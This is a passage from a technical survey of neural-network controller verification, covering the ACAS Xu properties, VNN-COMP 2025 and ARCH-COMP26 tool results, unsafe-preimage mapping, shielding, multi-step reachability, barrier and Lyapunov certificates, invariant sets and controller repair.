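The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4° of straight ahead and flies within about 2.4° of the opposite direction. In this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. If y₀ is its score and y₁ to y₄ are the scores of the four turns, the condition to prove is

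min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) < y₀.

A violation is an input at which y₀ is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This is the robot's rule with the sign reversed.

The box takes up about one part in 40 million of the full input space, so a million random tests drawn from that space would probably include no head-on encounters of this kind.

### What a proof or a counterexample means for the aircraft

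A SAFE verdict on property 3 means that the network advises a turn for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the box. It doesn't establish which turn the network advises or whether that turn prevents a collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 to 2,400 ft/s, so they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The property is a good check against an absurd answer, but avoiding the collision depends on the advice the aircraft received much earlier. Verifying that advice would require a model of how both aircraft move over many steps.

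Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples to property 3 for three of the 45 networks. Each counterexample is an encounter in which the network outputs "clear of conflict". All three networks are for aircraft whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and which have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. In such an encounter, the aircraft pass each other at different altitudes within a second, so advising no turn seems reasonable. Katz and colleagues had excluded these networks when they tested the property. The counterexamples are real, but they probably show that the property is too broad for these networks, not that the policy is dangerous.

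### From hours to seconds

Reluplex needed a lot of time for some of these proofs. Property 1, for example, covers a distant and much slower intruder, at least 55,948 ft away, and requires the score of "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. The table compares Reluplex's results with those of alpha-beta-CROWN at VNN-COMP 2025:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
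| 1 | proved for 41 networks, 2.7 hours each on average; timeout on 4 | proved for all 45, about 8 seconds each |
| 3 | proved for 42 networks, 11 minutes each on average | proved for 42, about 7.5 seconds each; refuted for 3 |
| 7 (one network only) | timeout | refuted in 6.4 seconds |

The program takes about 6 seconds to start, which accounts for most of the time in the last column. The proofs took roughly 2 seconds.

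The comparison reflects better hardware as well as better methods, because alpha-beta-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. But hardware alone can't account for a factor of several thousand. The verifier nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors, solved most cases of property 1 in one to three seconds, although at least two took it about a minute. Alpha-beta-CROWN, nnenum and a third tool, NeuralSAT, each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition within the 116-second limit per problem.

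One reason for caution is that developers have had years to tune their tools on these same 186 problems. The competition also had a benchmark that makes old problems harder without changing what they ask. A program called Relusplitter takes an existing network, some of them from ACAS Xu, and replaces stable neurons with unstable ones. One way to do this uses the identity

t = s + ReLU(t − s) − ReLU(s − t).

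A neuron that is always on passes its value t unchanged, so this expression can replace it. If s lies inside the range of t, both new neurons are unstable. The network still computes the same function, so it is exactly as safe as before, but a verifier now has more neurons to relax or split. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78% of these problems and nnenum 11%. The set also includes image classifiers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for ACAS Xu. Still, they show how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the way the network is written.

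### How the competition ranks the tools

VNN-COMP's organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark (10 per correct answer, −150 per wrong one), then scale the totals so that the best tool on that benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. In 2025, tools got no bonus for speed as long as they answered within the time limit.

The penalty for a wrong answer can decide the result of a benchmark. On cersyve, a set of 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers, the tool CORA gave 11 correct answers and one wrong one, for a total of 110 − 150 = −40 points, which the organisers counted as 0. Another tool, NNV, solved only three problems but made no mistakes and scored 25.

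Four of the benchmarks involve networks that act as controllers or are closely related to them. ACAS Xu is one. LinearizeNN contains a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and its properties compare the controller with a simpler linear model. In cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, the network to verify also contains the system's dynamics. The table gives the number of problems each tool solved:

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | LinearizeNN (60) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) |
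|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 186 | 60 | 12 | 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 60 | 10 | – |
| PyRAT | 185 | 60 | 8 | – |
| CORA | 183 | 60 | 11, 1 wrong | – |
| nnenum | 186 | 60 | – | – |
| SobolBox | 161, 1 wrong | 60 | 6 | – |
| NNV | 110 | 41 | 3 | – |

The leading tools now score almost the same in the first two columns. Cersyve does separate them, but it is a small benchmark. LSNC-ReLU can't be used to rank tools, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed it and was the only team to enter. Their tool's score of 80 out of 80 is still informative as an absolute result.

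SobolBox runs the network on many well-spread inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, all without computing sound bounds. On ACAS Xu this worked almost as well as some real verifiers. But on a benchmark of networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, it solved 10 problems out of 100 and was penalized on 33. A violation there can be confined to a few corners of the input space, like the three-neuron spike from the beginning.

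Across the 16 benchmarks of the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It lost nearly all of its points on cifar100, a set of 200 robustness problems for image classifiers. NNV won that benchmark with 190 claimed proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples on the same problems. The two counts add up to 219, so they can't both be right.

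The cause was the rule for checking counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a violation on one machine disappeared on another. They therefore published a second ranking that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In this ranking, 19 of NNV's claimed proofs were counted as wrong, its score on cifar100 fell from 100 to 0, and alpha-beta-CROWN reached the full 1,600 points. NNV's developers say that one of the methods they use for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

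Alpha-beta-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule. According to Zhou and colleagues, it won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. The organizers scheduled the next one for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verifiers on policies that did learn by trial and error. Besides ACAS Xu, it uses three control tasks:

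- In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.
- In LunarLander, it fires one of a spacecraft's engines, or none, to land gently.
- In Dubins rejoin, it steers an aircraft back into formation with a leader.

All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. Each problem is to determine whether adding bounded sensor noise to a given state can change the policy's action. The comparison is a plot of the number of properties each tool has verified against the total time it has taken.

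Marzari and colleagues found that many tools performed about equally well on property 1 of ACAS Xu, but their performance differed on the reinforcement-learned policies. There, tools based on bound propagation did consistently better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and alpha-beta-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled especially well.

This agrees with the theory, since a quick bound is often enough when the noise is small. However, the ranking of tools on ACAS Xu seems to depend on their versions and settings. On property 1 in the 2025 competition, nnenum usually finished in under three seconds, PyRAT sometimes took 76 seconds or more, and NNV solved none of the 45 problems in time.

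The plots are useful for choosing a tool but much less useful for judging the policies, because they show the number of verified properties without separating the rest into real violations and timeouts. Two tools with the same count may have solved different problems. Marzari and colleagues don't give the network sizes, the amount of noise, the time limits or the hardware, all of which strongly affect the times. Start-up time could matter too. If a tool takes 6 seconds to start and 1.5 seconds to prove each property, 100 properties take 750 seconds if it restarts every time and 156 seconds if it starts once.

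The benchmark verifies robustness, not safety, and doesn't check whether the action at the noise-free state is good. A CartPole policy that always pushes left would pass all these tests even though it would drop the pole almost immediately.

Two of LunarLander's eight inputs are flags that equal 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. If the noise box also perturbs these flags, it contains values such as 0.03. A counterexample with such a value would violate the property but would never occur in the simulator. It would be better to fix both flags and verify the policy separately for each combination that can occur.

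### Mapping the unsafe part of a region

When the verdict is UNSAFE, a developer usually wants to know where the policy fails. The set of all inputs in the region that lead to an unsafe output is called the unsafe preimage. Marzari and colleagues list several uses for it. Developers can collect more training data there, build a recovery mechanism that keeps the system away from it, or estimate from its size how serious the remaining risk is. (Size alone can mislead, because the system may visit a small unsafe region very often.)

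For the example policy with τ = 0.5, the unsafe preimage is the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are both below 0.3. An exact method would find it by going through the four on/off combinations of the two neurons. When both neurons are on, the output is 0.2 + x₁, so the policy is unsafe where x₁ < 0.3, which is a triangle within the region where both are on. The other three combinations each give another triangle, completing the square.

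In a larger network, the number of such pieces can be enormous. Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Marzari and colleagues note that exact methods often run out of memory because they break the preimage into so many pieces, and that the result is hard to interpret.

Approximate methods can use CROWN's linear bounds in two directions. To find inputs that are certainly unsafe, they look for pieces where the upper bound is below τ. On a square centred at the origin with side 2r, CROWN's upper bound for the example policy is 0.2 + 2r. With r = 0.14 the bound is 0.48, so the whole square is unsafe, and it covers 22% of the preimage. Sixteen squares of side 0.1 cover 44%, and a hundred squares of side 0.05 cover 69%. The squares never contain a safe input, but it takes more and more of them to get close to the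 edge of the preimage.

The methods use the lower bound to find inputs that are certainly safe. CROWN with slopes of 0 and 1 gave the four lower bounds 0.2 + x₁, 0.2 − x₁, 0.2 + x₂ and 0.2 − x₂, each valid on the whole box. The first is at least 0.5 wherever x₁ ≥ 0.3, and the others are at least 0.5 wherever x₁ ≤ −0.3, x₂ ≥ 0.3 and x₂ ≤ −0.3, respectively. Everything outside the square is therefore safe, and in this case the four bounds give the exact edge of the preimage without any splitting.

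The upper bounds give an inner approximation, which contains only unsafe inputs but may miss some. The lower bounds give an outer approximation, which contains all the unsafe inputs but may include safe ones. PREMAP, which Marzari and colleagues describe, can compute both using bound propagation and repeated splitting.

Two other methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, rely partly on sampling. Such a method can run the policy on 1,500 random points in a box and, if every output is unsafe, mark the whole box as unsafe with high confidence. If at least 0.3% of the box were safe, the chance of getting only unsafe outputs would be about 1% at most. This takes much less work than a proof, but some inputs in the box may be safe. RF-ProVe uses randomised decision trees to propose the boxes.

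The next table gives Marzari and colleagues' results. Coverage is the share of the unsafe preimage that the method found, and error is the share of the marked region that lies outside the preimage. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% covered, 0% error, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
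| CartPole | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

On VCAS, an exact method found the last 9% of the preimage but took 6,352 seconds, about 500 times as long as PREMAP. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are faster than PREMAP but give up soundness. On VCAS, ε-ProVe is 20 times as fast as PREMAP and RF-ProVe is 43 times as fast. On LunarLander, RF-ProVe saves less than a third of the time, so there is little reason to accept its errors. On Dubins rejoin, it is ten times as fast as PREMAP and also covers more of the preimage.

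If a developer uses the map to choose states for further training, a few safe states wrongly marked unsafe do no harm. Unsafe states missing from the map are more of a problem. PREMAP's map of CartPole contains no false alarms, but it leaves out a quarter of the unsafe preimage, so a state outside the marked region may still be unsafe.

The same sampling methods can map the safe part of a region if the user swaps the safe and unsafe outputs. An error of 0.3% would then mean that 0.3% of the region marked as safe is unsafe. That could be acceptable in a report on the policy's general quality, but not in a safety proof.

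### Using the verdicts at run time

A shield checks the policy's proposed action before the system carries it out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This can be slow, for example if the shield has to simulate the next state and search for a safe alternative. Verification-guided shielding avoids most of this work by running the shield only where the policy might fail.

Before deployment, the verifier divides the input region into pieces and tries to prove each one safe. During operation, the system looks up which piece the current state belongs to. The policy acts on its own if that piece is marked SAFE, and the shield switches on if it is marked UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. A timeout during verification leaves a piece UNKNOWN, so the shield uses some extra computing time during operation, but the system is no less safe.

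With τ = 0.5, the example policy needs a shield only inside its unsafe square, which is 9% of the box. The lookup takes four comparisons. A map isn't really needed for a requirement this simple, because the system could compare the command with 0.5 directly and raise it if necessary. A map is useful when checking an action takes much longer than running the policy.

This only works if the SAFE verdicts are sound. The shield has to run everywhere the verifier hasn't proved safe, which requires an outer approximation of the unsafe preimage. If the shield ran only in the regions PREMAP marked unsafe for CartPole, it would be off in a quarter of the cases where it was needed.

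A policy can also choose its actions directly from a verifier's bounds. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Everett, Lütjens and How consider policies that score each action by its expected future reward. Normally, the policy takes the action with the highest score at the observed state. Their method instead computes a certified lower bound on each action's score over all the states consistent with the sensor reading, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

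Suppose the robot measures a distance d of 1.00 m to some object, with an error of up to 5 cm, and its scores near that distance are

- 3 + 40(d − 1) for driving forward,
- 2 + 10(d − 1) for turning left.

At the measured distance, forward scores 3 and left scores 2. But if the true distance is 0.95 m, forward scores only 1 and left scores 1.5. These are the lowest scores for each action within the range, so the method chooses left. This lowers the expected reward if the reading is accurate, but improves the worst case.

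The method needs only one backward calculation per action and no splitting, so it is practical to run while the system is operating. It never returns UNKNOWN, since some action always has the highest lower bound. But loose bounds can make it choose an action that is worse than another at every state in the range. This can't happen with exact bounds, because the better action's minimum is also higher.

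Everett, Lütjens and How report that the method made policies more robust to noise in simulated pedestrian avoidance, in CartPole and in the video game Pong. But the method doesn't certify that the chosen action is safe. The lower bound applies to the network's own score, so if training left the network with a high score for driving into an obstacle, the method will choose that action too.

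## A controller with a model of its surroundings, over one step and many

For next-state safety, the policy π and the dynamics D form a single function,

x⁺ = F(x) = D(x, π(x)).

The one-step reachable set is the set of all next states F(x) for x in the input region. Control engineers call the policy the controller, and they call the controller and dynamics together the closed loop.

Take a system with one state variable, x⁺ = x + u, where u is the action, and the policy

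π(x) = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x).

This is −x/2 written with two neurons, so the next state is x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, the reachable set runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

Bounding the policy and the dynamics separately would give [−1.5, 1.5], because separate ranges ignore that the action depends on x. In a single graph, CROWN bounds the next state from above by replacing ReLU(−x) with its upper line, (1 − x)/2, and ReLU(x), which has a negative coefficient, with its lower line, αx:

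x⁺ ≤ x + (1 − x)/4 − αx/2 = ¼ + (¾ − α/2)x.

With α = 0 this is at most 1, and with α = 1 it is at most 0.5, which is exact. The lower bound is symmetric.

### Why one safe step does not guarantee two

With the policy u = x, the same system becomes x⁺ = 2x, and the state moves away from zero. Suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 2.5 and the state starts between −1 and 1. After one step the state is between −2 and 2, so the verdict is SAFE. After two steps it can reach 4, which is outside the safe set. The certificate was correct, but it covered only steps that start between −1 and 1, and the second step can start from a state as large as 2.

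The state stays safe for k steps only if it starts within 2.5/2ᵏ of zero. This distance is 0.625 for two steps and about 0.0024 for ten, and x = 0 is the only starting state that stays safe forever.

In this example, a better policy could still bring the state back after the first step, but sometimes no policy can. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already going too fast for braking to prevent a later collision. Suppose the car is 10 m from an obstacle, drives at 5 m/s and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 4.5 m in the first second and 3.5 m in the next. That leaves 2 m, but the car would travel 2.5 m in the third second, so it crashes. A one-step check finds nothing wrong until the third second, when every available action leads to a crash.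 But the crash was unavoidable from the start, because the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s.

The losing set is the set of states from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. For this car, those are the states whose distance d is less than v²/2, where v is the speed.

### When one step is enough

With the first policy, x⁺ = 0.5x, so the box [−1, 1] maps into [−0.5, 0.5]. The next state is still in the box, so the same proof applies to every later step. A set that the system cannot leave once inside is called forward invariant. If the system starts in such a set and the set contains no unsafe state, the one-step proof is enough to show that the system stays safe indefinitely.

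A disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, is an extra input with its own limits:

x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

If |w| ≤ 0.4, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in absolute value, so the box is still invariant. If |w| can reach 0.6, the state x = 1 can move to 1.1, so the box is no longer invariant and the proof correctly fails. A loose bound can make the proof fail even when the box is invariant. With α = 0, CROWN's bound of 1 for the undisturbed system rises to 1.4 under a disturbance of 0.4, which is too loose to confirm invariance.

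The failure at 0.6 shows only that this box is not invariant. A box from −r to r is invariant if 0.5r + |w| ≤ r, which means r ≥ 2|w|. For a disturbance of 0.6, the box [−1.2, 1.2] is invariant and lies well inside the safe set |x| ≤ 2.5. If one box fails, a user can therefore try a larger or smaller one before concluding anything about the policy.

Alpha-beta-CROWN can check invariance directly if the user passes the same box as the input region and as the set of allowed outputs. Song and colleagues prove, by the induction above, that the box is forward invariant if verification succeeds.

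### How boxes grow over several steps

Many safety questions concern a limited number of steps, for example whether a drone gets past an obstacle. The obvious method is to compute a box that contains all states reachable after the first step, use it as the input region for the second step, and so on. Each box is sound, but the boxes can grow even when the set of reachable states doesn't.

The standard example is a rotation. The state has two variables, starts in the square where both run from −1 to 1, and turns by 45 degrees at each step. After one step, the square's corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest axis-aligned box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in each variable, and the system can't reach half of the box's area. The next step rotates the whole box, including the unreachable states. The box widens by a factor of √2 at each step, so after ten steps it is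 32 times as wide as the original square. The true set has turned by 450 degrees and is the original square again.

Splitting the starting square makes the final boxes smaller, since each piece widens by the same factor but starts smaller. With 32 × 32 pieces, the boxes after ten steps would reach just under 2 instead of 32. This division takes 1,024 pieces with two state variables and would take about a billion with six.

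Bounding several steps as one graph is often better. For the ten rotations, the backward calculation carries its coefficients through all of them before minimising over the starting box, so the result is exact. If the graph contains ReLUs, however, each extra step adds layers, which loosen the bounds and increase the computation.

A compromise is to box only every few steps. If we box the rotation after every fifth step, the width after ten steps is 2 times the original instead of 32. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use this method, which they call incremental verification, to train controllers with verified bounds in the loss function. The table gives their times for 20 rounds of training on one region, in seconds, first with segments and then with all steps in one graph:

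| Steps | Lane following | Vehicle avoidance | 2D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4 / 9.6 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 8.4 / 8.8 |
| 10 | 9.4 / 38.1 | 16.1 / 47.6 | 13.7 / 35.8 |
| 15 | 17.4 / 105.9 | 19.8 / 110.5 | 15.9 / 86.8 |
| 20 | 24.8 / 185.5 | 25.5 / 187.1 | 19.6 / 152.1 |

Verifying 20 steps in one graph takes four to five times as long as verifying 10, roughly as expected if the work grows with the square of the depth. Verifying the 20 steps in segments takes about an eighth as long as verifying them in one graph. It also saves memory, because the program only has to hold the current segment's graph.

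### Training a controller for a provable horizon

Wu and colleagues train a controller so that its safety over K steps can be proved, rather than verifying a finished one. They compute the bounds with the alpha-beta-CROWN toolbox.

Training starts with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method and a grid of small boxes that covers the starting states. In phase k, the verifier bounds the state after k steps for each grid box. If a bound overlaps an obstacle, the overlap adds a penalty to the training loss. For a forbidden interval from a to b and a computed range from l to u, the penalty is

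max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0),

which is zero when the range lies entirely to one side of the interval. Gradient descent can lower this penalty by making the controller safer or by making it easier to bound. When phase k is over, phase k + 1 begins. A controller that improves at step 20 can get worse at step 5, so the program stores the grid boxes that came close to a violation and keeps training on them.

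Some starting states usually remain without a safety proof. Wu and colleagues group these states by the obstacle involved and fine-tune a separate copy of the controller for each group. When the system runs, it looks up its starting state once and uses the controller that has a proof for that state.

The next table compares the proved horizon, the number of steps for which every starting state has a safety proof, with that of the best of five other training methods. The rewards measure task performance, and the last column gives the highest reward among the other methods.

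| Task | State variables | Proved horizon | Best other horizon | Reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

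The gain in provable steps is large, but the other methods didn't train for provability, so the gain mainly shows that such training works. The short horizons in the fourth column also look worse than they are, because a few difficult starting states can limit the horizon for the whole region. In lane following, one of the other methods had a proof over all 80 steps for 99.8% of the starting region, but the last 0.2% limited its horizon to seven steps. This is why separate controllers help. On the 3D quadrotor, a single controller had a proof for 74.7% of the region, and several together covered all of it.

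The proved horizons are short in real time. The quadrotor models advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states and found no violation in full episodes of 500 steps, but safety beyond the proved horizon has only been tested. They acknowledge that a proof over finitely many steps is clearly weaker than forward invariance, but argue that such a proof is the more practical goal.

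### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions

Forward invariance is hard to achieve partly because boxes often have the wrong shape. If the rotation also shrinks the state by 20% at each step, the system spirals towards the origin. The square still isn't invariant, because the corner (1, 1) moves to about (0, 1.13), which is outside it. Tighter bounds therefore can't prove the square invariant. The disc of radius 1 is invariant, because every state moves closer to the centre.

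The input region has to be a box, but the safety condition can describe any shape through a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Such a function is a barrier function if it meets three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state,
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state,
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(F(x)) ≥ 0.

The third condition makes the set invariant and involves only one step. It is an implication, so the verifier can check it over a box as "h(x) < 0 or h(F(x)) ≥ 0". The graph contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of h, one for the current state and one for the next. A common alternative is the single inequality

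h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

This avoids the OR but is stricter, because it also restricts what happens outside the set. For the disc, h(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂², and h(F(x)) = 0.64h(x) + 0.36, so the inequality holds with γ = 0.36.

The box must contain the whole set where h ≥ 0. Otherwise the system could move to a part of the set that the verifier never checked.

The braking car shows how a barrier function can bring the future into a one-step condition. Take h = d − v²/2, which is negative on the losing set. While the car brakes as hard as it can, one second changes h to

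(d − v + ½) − (v − 1)²/2 = d − v²/2,

so h stays the same. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 can therefore always stop in time. The car in the example starts with h = 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so this check detects the problem before the first second has passed.

A Lyapunov function V works similarly but proves more. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(F(x)) < V(x)

at every state except the target. Since V never rises, every set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the checked box is invariant. For continuous V and F, the steady decrease also means that states in such a set move towards the target. For the spiral, V can be the squared distance from the origin, which falls to 64% of its value at each step.

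Both sides of the Lyapunov inequality are zero at the target, so a box that contains the target can't pass the strict test. The user can either exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and check separately that the system stays near the target, or allow a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, V could rise by 10⁻⁶ at every step. The set V(x) ≤ c is still invariant if V clearly decreases near the set's edge.

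As Kresse and colleagues point out, these functions replace reasoning about whole trajectories with queries about a single step, but someone has to find a suitable function first. In practice h or V is often another neural network, trained together with the controller. The proof can also take a long time, as with the planar quadrotor, whose stability proof took 22 hours.

### Fitting an invariant set to a finished controller

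Training a Lyapunov function and a controller together doesn't help an authority that has to certify a controller it can't change. Song and colleagues address this case by keeping the controller fixed and changing the coordinates.

In the spiral example, we can stretch the plane outward from the origin so that the disc of radius 1 becomes the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. A point's largest coordinate, in absolute value, then equals its original distance from the origin. That distance shrinks by 20% at each step, so the square maps into itself in the new coordinates.

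For a real controller nobody knows the right change of coordinates, so Song and colleagues train an invertible neural network T to find one. They fix the target set as the cube from −1 to 1 in the new coordinates and adjust T until the cube looks invariant. The training penalises states that leave a slightly smaller cube within three steps. It uses random points, points on the boundary, difficult cases from earlier rounds, and points found by gradient search that move as far outside as possible.

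Alpha-beta-CROWN then has to prove that the function

y⁺ = T(F(T⁻¹(y)))

maps the cube into itself. If it does, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is invariant too. A state x in that set has T(x) in the cube, the next step keeps it in the cube, and T⁻¹ takes the result back. The training needs no guarantee of its own, because a poorly chosen T can only make the proof fail.

Song and colleagues found a set for each of the 45 controllers they tested and proved it invariant. The controllers were small, with 128 neurons for the pendulum and cart pole and 24 for PVTOL, a model of an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. The table compares the volumes of the sets with those of the boxes that experts would have preferred.

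| System | State variables | Controllers | Median volume | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1.307 | 1.800 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 20 | 0.346 | 0.896 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 5 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

The comparison method found no set for any of the 45, but it was at a disadvantage. Its original version adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch this off to match their problem.

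The PVTOL sets have only about 0.02% of the preferred volume, but they span at least half of the preferred range in four of the six variables, and typically more than the full range in three of those four. A surrounding box with the median ranges as its sides has a volume of about 4.2. The set fills roughly 0.3% of that box, so it must be a thin, slanted or curved sliver. An operator can't tell from separate limits on position, speed and angle whether the aircraft is inside the set, and has to compute T(x) and check that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

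An invariant set can also be too wide. The cart-pole sets typically allow the pole's angle to vary over 0.63 radians, while the preferred range was 0.2. If safety required keeping the angle within the preferred range, these sets would contain unsafe states, and their invariance wouldn't prove safety. The verifier would also have to check that the set contains no unsafe states.

### Repairing a controller that fails

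If a check fails, ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, works backward from the unsafe state. The obvious repair, blocking the action that leads to that state, would change the braking car's action in the third second, when it is too late.

The program follows boxes of states forward. If a box reaches an unsafe state, the program looks for a different action one step earlier. If no action helps, it goes back another step and looks for two safe actions in a row, then three, and so on. When it proves that a state has no safe continuation, it adds that state to the losing set, so later searches can stop there. Once the program has found a safe continuation for every failing box, it looks for one controller that satisfies them all. This can fail if two continuations need different actions in the same part of the state space, in which case the program goes further back. After each repair,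 it verifies the affected steps again.

The controllers in this work divide the state space into a grid of cells and take one fixed action in each cell. The program therefore doesn't have to relax any neurons, and the bounds don't come from alpha-beta-CROWN. The program can also change the action in one cell without affecting any other. A ReLU network is harder to repair locally. Kresse and colleagues tried adding a small patch network to a ReLU controller, but the patch needed 2,350 extra parameters, and the verifier they used couldn't process the patched network.

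One of ReachECO's three test tasks is adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, and the reachable sets stopped growing, which proves safety for an unlimited time. With starting distances of up to 30, this took an average of 163 seconds without a losing set, 29 seconds when ReachECO built one during the search, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. With distances of up to 100 and the exact set, the repair changed the action in 8% of cases, while retraining on the failures changed it in 97%. The repaired controllers also had a higher average reward than the originals, 3,861 compared with 2,434.

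The second task is docking a spacecraft, which takes more than 850 steps. One of the three controllers needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of the simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO repaired it in just over an hour by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier couldn't rule one out at the third step. Repairing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough for a proof. Sampled runs rarely visited some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the bounds may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but they have a proof for the repaired controller.

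### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers, complements VNN-COMP, which tests networks mostly on their own. ARCH-COMP's systems run in continuous time, but the controller reads the state only at regular intervals and usually holds its action constant in between. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers don't rank the tools.

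CROWN-Reach extends alpha-beta-CROWN's methods to these systems. It bounds the controller with CROWN or α-CROWN and follows the dynamics with Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. Because the polynomial records how the state variables depend on one another, it avoids much of the growth that boxes cause. A Taylor model would be exact for the 45-degree rotation. CROWN-Reach also splits the starting region when the result is too loose and searches for counterexamples by sampling.

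CORA proved 14 of the 23 benchmark instances, refuted seven and left two undecided. Simulating a system in continuous time introduces numerical errors, so CORA encloses the simulated run with sound bounds before it reports a violation.

One of the undecided cases is spacecraft docking over 40 seconds. The simulated runs stay well behaved, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to prove anything. Kresse and colleagues succeeded on a longer version with a larger starting region, but they used their own grid-based controllers, which probably explains much of the difference.

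The navigation benchmark compares two controllers with the same architecture, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. It verified the cart-pole benchmark only after the starting range of each of the four variables was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting region.

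### What rests on the model

A next-state certificate holds for the real system only if, for every state in the region, the model can produce the real next state under some permitted disturbance. The disturbance bounds must therefore cover every difference between the model and the real system.

Some differences between the model and the real system come from treating time as discrete steps. The discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks use Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step. For a quantity x that decays at a rate equal to its size, a step of 0.1 seconds gives 0.9x, while the true value is about 0.905x. If x is between −1 and 1, the error is below 0.005, and adding a disturbance of that size to the model covers it. Checking only the state at each step can also miss a collision, because a robot that moves 1 m per step can be in front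 of a thin post at one step and behind it at the next. Kresse and colleagues bound all the states in between, and Song and colleagues explain how to enlarge an invariant set to cover them.

The model that Wu and colleagues use is itself a neural network, with two hidden layers of 6 to 16 neurons, that approximates the equations of motion. The proofs treat this network as the true dynamics and include no bound on its error. A user could account for part of this error by using the same verifier to bound the difference between the network and the equations over the whole region, then adding the result as a disturbance.

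Even a small error can matter over many steps. Suppose the model is off by at most e per step and the system magnifies differences by a factor of L. After k steps the total error can reach

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the total error is about 1,160e, so an error of 0.0001 per step can grow to 0.12, which is more than the width of the moving obstacles in the quadrotor task. With L = 0.5, the total never exceeds 2e, so controllers that strongly pull the state back tolerate model errors well.

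The model also includes the controller's timing. Immrax can't yet represent a controller that holds its action between readings, so it analyses one that reacts continuously. Its results on these benchmarks therefore apply to a slightly different system from the one specified.

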